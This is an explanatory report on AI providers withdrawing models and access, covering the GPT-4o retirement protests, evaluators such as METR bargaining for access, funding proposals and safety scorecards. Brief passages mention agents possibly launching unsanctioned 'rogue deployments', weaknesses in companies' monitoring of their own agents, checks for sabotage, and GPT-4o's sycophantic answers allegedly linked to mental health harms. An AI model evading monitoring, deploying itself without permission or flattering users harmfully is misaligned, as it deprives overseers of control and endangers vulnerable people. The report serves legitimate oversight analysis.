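Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Users who complained about losing their choice of model demanded rights, such as a say in OpenAI's decisions, in 28% of their posts, compared with 15% of other posts. This suggests that people object partly to how a company removes a product, but the posts came from only 381 accounts, and the study can't establish what caused the protest.

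Lai argues that users protested because they couldn't leave. Many saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they couldn't recreate it with another company's model. But subscribers could still cancel, and OpenAI credited its paying customers with the reversal. In Hirschman's terms, their voice probably carried more weight because exit would have cost OpenAI money.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the qualities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose it, the share among paying customers was higher. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people.

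After the August protest, OpenAI promised substantial notice before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. It gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice of the February retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement, which OpenAI did not postpone.

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts by topic and by the reasons users gave. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said there was no equivalent alternative. These users wanted OpenAI to change its decision, and only 2% of all the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about switching to something else.

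Those who looked for a way to keep the model had trouble finding one. OpenAI had offered developers the version used in ChatGPT through its API, as chatgpt-4o-latest, but removed it on 17 February, four days after retiring the model from ChatGPT. Developers had received about three months' notice, but a ChatGPT user who first looked for an alternative in late January had less than three weeks. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed snapshot of the later version.

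GPT-4o also raised serious safety concerns. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly agreeable answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Its AI-written summary attributes the retirement to these concerns, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon had called the model "insufficiently aligned" in November and argued that the campaign to save it was a symptom of the problem, because GPT-4o was so good at pleasing people. If the campaign had succeeded, it might have kept a harmful product available. But because the model was retired, outsiders can no longer query the later version to investigate how it behaved.

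The GPT-4o case shows that a provider can reverse a withdrawal within days when many paying customers notice it and care. It is much weaker evidence of how a provider will treat a few evaluators, who don't pay for access and can lose it without consumers noticing.

### Forums and purchasing terms

Developers who complain on a provider's forum can reach the people who build the product, but they can't do much if those people refuse. Their clearest success was getting file names back into Claude Code's detailed view, which took Anthropic little effort. Developers who asked Google to restore its models' raw reasoning got only a sympathetic reply. Nobody in OpenAI's thread on Evals asked the company to keep the product.

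Large customers can negotiate before they sign, while the provider still wants the sale. For example, the US government's agreement with OpenAI requires the company to keep providing a service during a dispute. Organisations also get extra time when OpenAI retires a model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says they can switch on selected older models for a limited time, and *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says Enterprise customers could keep using GPT-5 until 19 February, six days longer than most users.

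These terms protect the customer's own work, but a customer could also use them to protect outside testing. For example, a bank might agree to adopt a provider's new models only if a named evaluator had tested each one first and could publish the results. The provider would then risk losing a customer if it denied the evaluator access. None of the cases in this reference involves such a term, and a bank would have to care enough about outside testing to use some of its bargaining power to get one.

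### What evaluators can bargain with

Evaluators depend on providers for access, so an evaluator who openly criticises a provider may lose the next engagement. But a provider also needs evaluators who are free to criticise it, because customers and regulators would learn very little from the approval of evaluators who could never publish bad news.

METR's recent experience suggests that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company. In March it found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and in October it got employee-like access at Anthropic. It also helped expose weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it in November. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May.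 The Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

The companies still had some control over that report. METR gave each of them a private version and let them approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR is also unusually well known, so a company that dropped it would have to explain why. A smaller evaluator might not be invited back, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. When they wrote about the Hugging Face incident, even METR and Redwood Research admitted that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in.

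METR doesn't depend on the companies for money. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It also doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, according to its fundraising page, *METR*. The companies do give it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models.

In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months (METR's *Updates*). In October 2024, a philanthropic fund had committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND together, according to RAND (2024). With that much money, METR can turn down a bad agreement without laying off staff. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model, and it may not be able to hire enough people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to find researchers despite its fundraising,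 according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Many people with the right skills work for AI companies, as Barnes once did.

A provider can also cite security as a reason to refuse an evaluator access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The disclosure was honest, but it could make METR's next negotiation over access harder.

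### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Other evaluators may not be able to rely on donors. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in a CNBC article reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be $9.5 million for a company that spent $19 billion and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. Evaluators would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

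Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. A common fund would remove the incentive to ignore problems, because an evaluator who annoyed one company could still get work from the fund.

The proposal does less about access, which is METR's main problem. A company could pay its share and still give the evaluator only three days with a model. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators need sufficient access, a protected way to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund would have trouble imposing penalties, since a penalized company could stop contributing. Rotation also has a drawback, because an evaluator would have to leave just as it had learned how a company works.

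### Refusing to work or to endorse

An evaluator offered bad terms can decline the work, but this hurts the company only if somebody expects the evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice creates some expectation. However, it also excuses companies that can't find an evaluator, so refusals could even help the company. An evaluator that refuses should therefore say publicly what the company offered, if its confidentiality agreement allows this.

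Auditors will have more leverage from 2028, when an Illinois law begins to require audits. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If all the qualified auditors insisted on seeing the same records, a developer would have to agree or break the law.

Evaluators can also do the work but refuse to let a company overstate it, as METR did early in its history. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had piloted only "informal" pre-release testing with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and that it had no formal arrangements or commitments to provide access. Companies could no longer plausibly claim that METR had audited their models, and METR didn't have to give up any access to make this clear.

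The same approach works in an evaluation report. Suppose an evaluator asked for ten checkpoints from a training run and received two. It could write that it found no sign of sabotage, or that it found none in the two checkpoints it saw and that the company withheld the other eight. Both are true, but the first would probably make readers too confident about the rest of the training run. The second also gives a regulator or customer something specific to ask the company about, without revealing technical secrets.

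*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators report the limits of their results and any conflicts of interest. METR did so in June when it disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI has since given Apollo better publication terms, though there is no evidence that METR's disclosure was the reason.

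Such a statement doesn't restore any access, and the company can quote the favourable sentence in its publicity and leave out the rest. Auditors can also make one only if their contract allows it. Under the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions independently.

### Staff, journalists and parliaments

Employees often know about a loss of access before outsiders do, but talking about it can be risky. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed believe they were fired for their safety warnings or contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

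The researchers then published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and it signed agreements with four evaluators in November. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out. But the company said in its 9 October reply, reproduced by Financial Express, that it was already finalising contracts, so it might have signed them without the letter.

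The effect on other employees is worrying. Balesni, one of the three, wrote that former colleagues were afraid that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, but people at OpenAI weren't commenting. Anthropic has encouraged employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This has reduced the problem for METR's team, because employees who have permission to talk don't have to become whistleblowers to do so.

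Journalists and parliaments can make a provider or a government explain itself in public. After AISI's director wrote to a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1, journalists uncovered the White House's request to withhold new models. The US reportedly dropped the request within weeks. The publicity may have helped, but British ministers were also negotiating with the US, and nobody has said publicly why the White House changed its position.

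Evaluators can also take their case to legislators. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September. Legislators can question a company freely because they don't depend on it for access, though the company may not have to answer.

### What a public scorecard measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Three of these concern external testing:

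- whether outsiders independently review the company's safety evaluations
- whether outsiders test its models before release
- whether it pays people who report vulnerabilities

If every indicator counted equally, these three would make up about 8% of a company's grade, though the seven reviewers chose their own weights. A company could therefore shut out an evaluator without losing much of its overall grade. The index has no separate indicator for withdrawn access.

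OpenAI came first in the category that includes external testing, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers, but its C+ there was the same grade Anthropic and Google DeepMind got. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day OpenAI announced the closure of Evals, so these grades don't reflect the closure or the access disputes that followed.

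It is hard to find a company that changed course because of the index. Meta, the best candidate, rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for reporting flaws that could contribute to catastrophic risks. But the institute also noted that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which could explain much of the improvement. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

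Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that five of the nine had answered it, after almost no interest at first. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that the institute campaigns on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This gives a company an easy reason to dismiss a bad grade, though it doesn't make the grade wrong.

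A scorecard would put more pressure on companies over withdrawals if it listed the tools and access each company had ended since the previous edition. Readers could check the list themselves without having to trust the reviewers.

### Why some withdrawals meet more resistance

The following table compares the main cases.

| Case | Notice | Substitute | Enforceable right | Who objected | Outcome |
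|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Little or none | GPT-5 | None to keep the model; perhaps a refund in the EU | Consumers, including paying customers | Restored within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | As above | Many of the same kinds of users, with more posts | Retired on schedule |
| OpenAI's Evals | About 180 days | Promptfoo | Perhaps an export of customers' data in the EU | A few forum users, mostly about the move | Timetable unchanged in mid-November |
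| Perspective API | At least ten months | No close equivalent | None known | Researchers, who asked for the models and guidelines | No public reply known |
| Raw reasoning in Google's AI Studio | None reported | Summaries | None known | Developers | Google offered to explore a return; summaries remained |
| File names in Claude Code | None reported | A count of files, and a detailed view | None known | Developers | Anthropic changed the detailed view |
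| Mythos 5.1 and AISI | None reported | None | None | AISI's director, unnamed British officials | UK testing of new models continued; access to Mythos 5.1 not established |

We know about these few cases because somebody noticed and wrote about them. Withdrawals that nobody contests are the least likely to leave a record. Comparing these cases can therefore suggest why people object but can't establish the causes.

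People are probably more likely to object to a withdrawal they can see. ChatGPT users noticed GPT-4o's absence the next time they opened the app, while users of a product tested with Evals couldn't see that the tests were gone. But people don't always object to a loss they know about. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and in its announcement it singled out GPT-4o as needing special explanation.

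That difference fits the idea that people object when a few of them lose a lot. The average #keep4o account in Wu's collection posted about ten times, which suggests strong feelings among a fairly small group. AISI also had a lot to lose from being excluded. When Jigsaw closes Perspective, by contrast, the harm will fall on many researchers and readers, each of whom may lose only the ability to check a few old results.

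The lack of a substitute explains the reaction to some withdrawals better than others. AISI couldn't get Mythos 5.1 from anyone else, and many GPT-4o users felt that nothing could replace their model. Evals customers had Promptfoo as a substitute and complained mostly about the instructions. Perspective has no close equivalent, but its closure has led to a research paper and some requests to Jigsaw rather than a mass campaign.

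Critics can cite a company's earlier promises when they object to a withdrawal. When OpenAI's agreements with evaluators turned out to be narrow, critics could quote Sam Altman's pledge of "employee-like access", and Apollo could compare its own scope with what OpenAI had announced. But an objection can succeed without an earlier promise. The August protest over GPT-4o, the one that succeeded, came before OpenAI promised substantial notice.

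None of these explanations accounts for why OpenAI gave in to the protest in August but not in February. The model was the same, its users were just as attached to it, and they posted more the second time. By February, OpenAI had newer models it considered good enough, had given some advance notice, and had figures showing that few people still used GPT-4o. It also faced lawsuits over the model. Any of these could have made the protest easier to ignore, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most.
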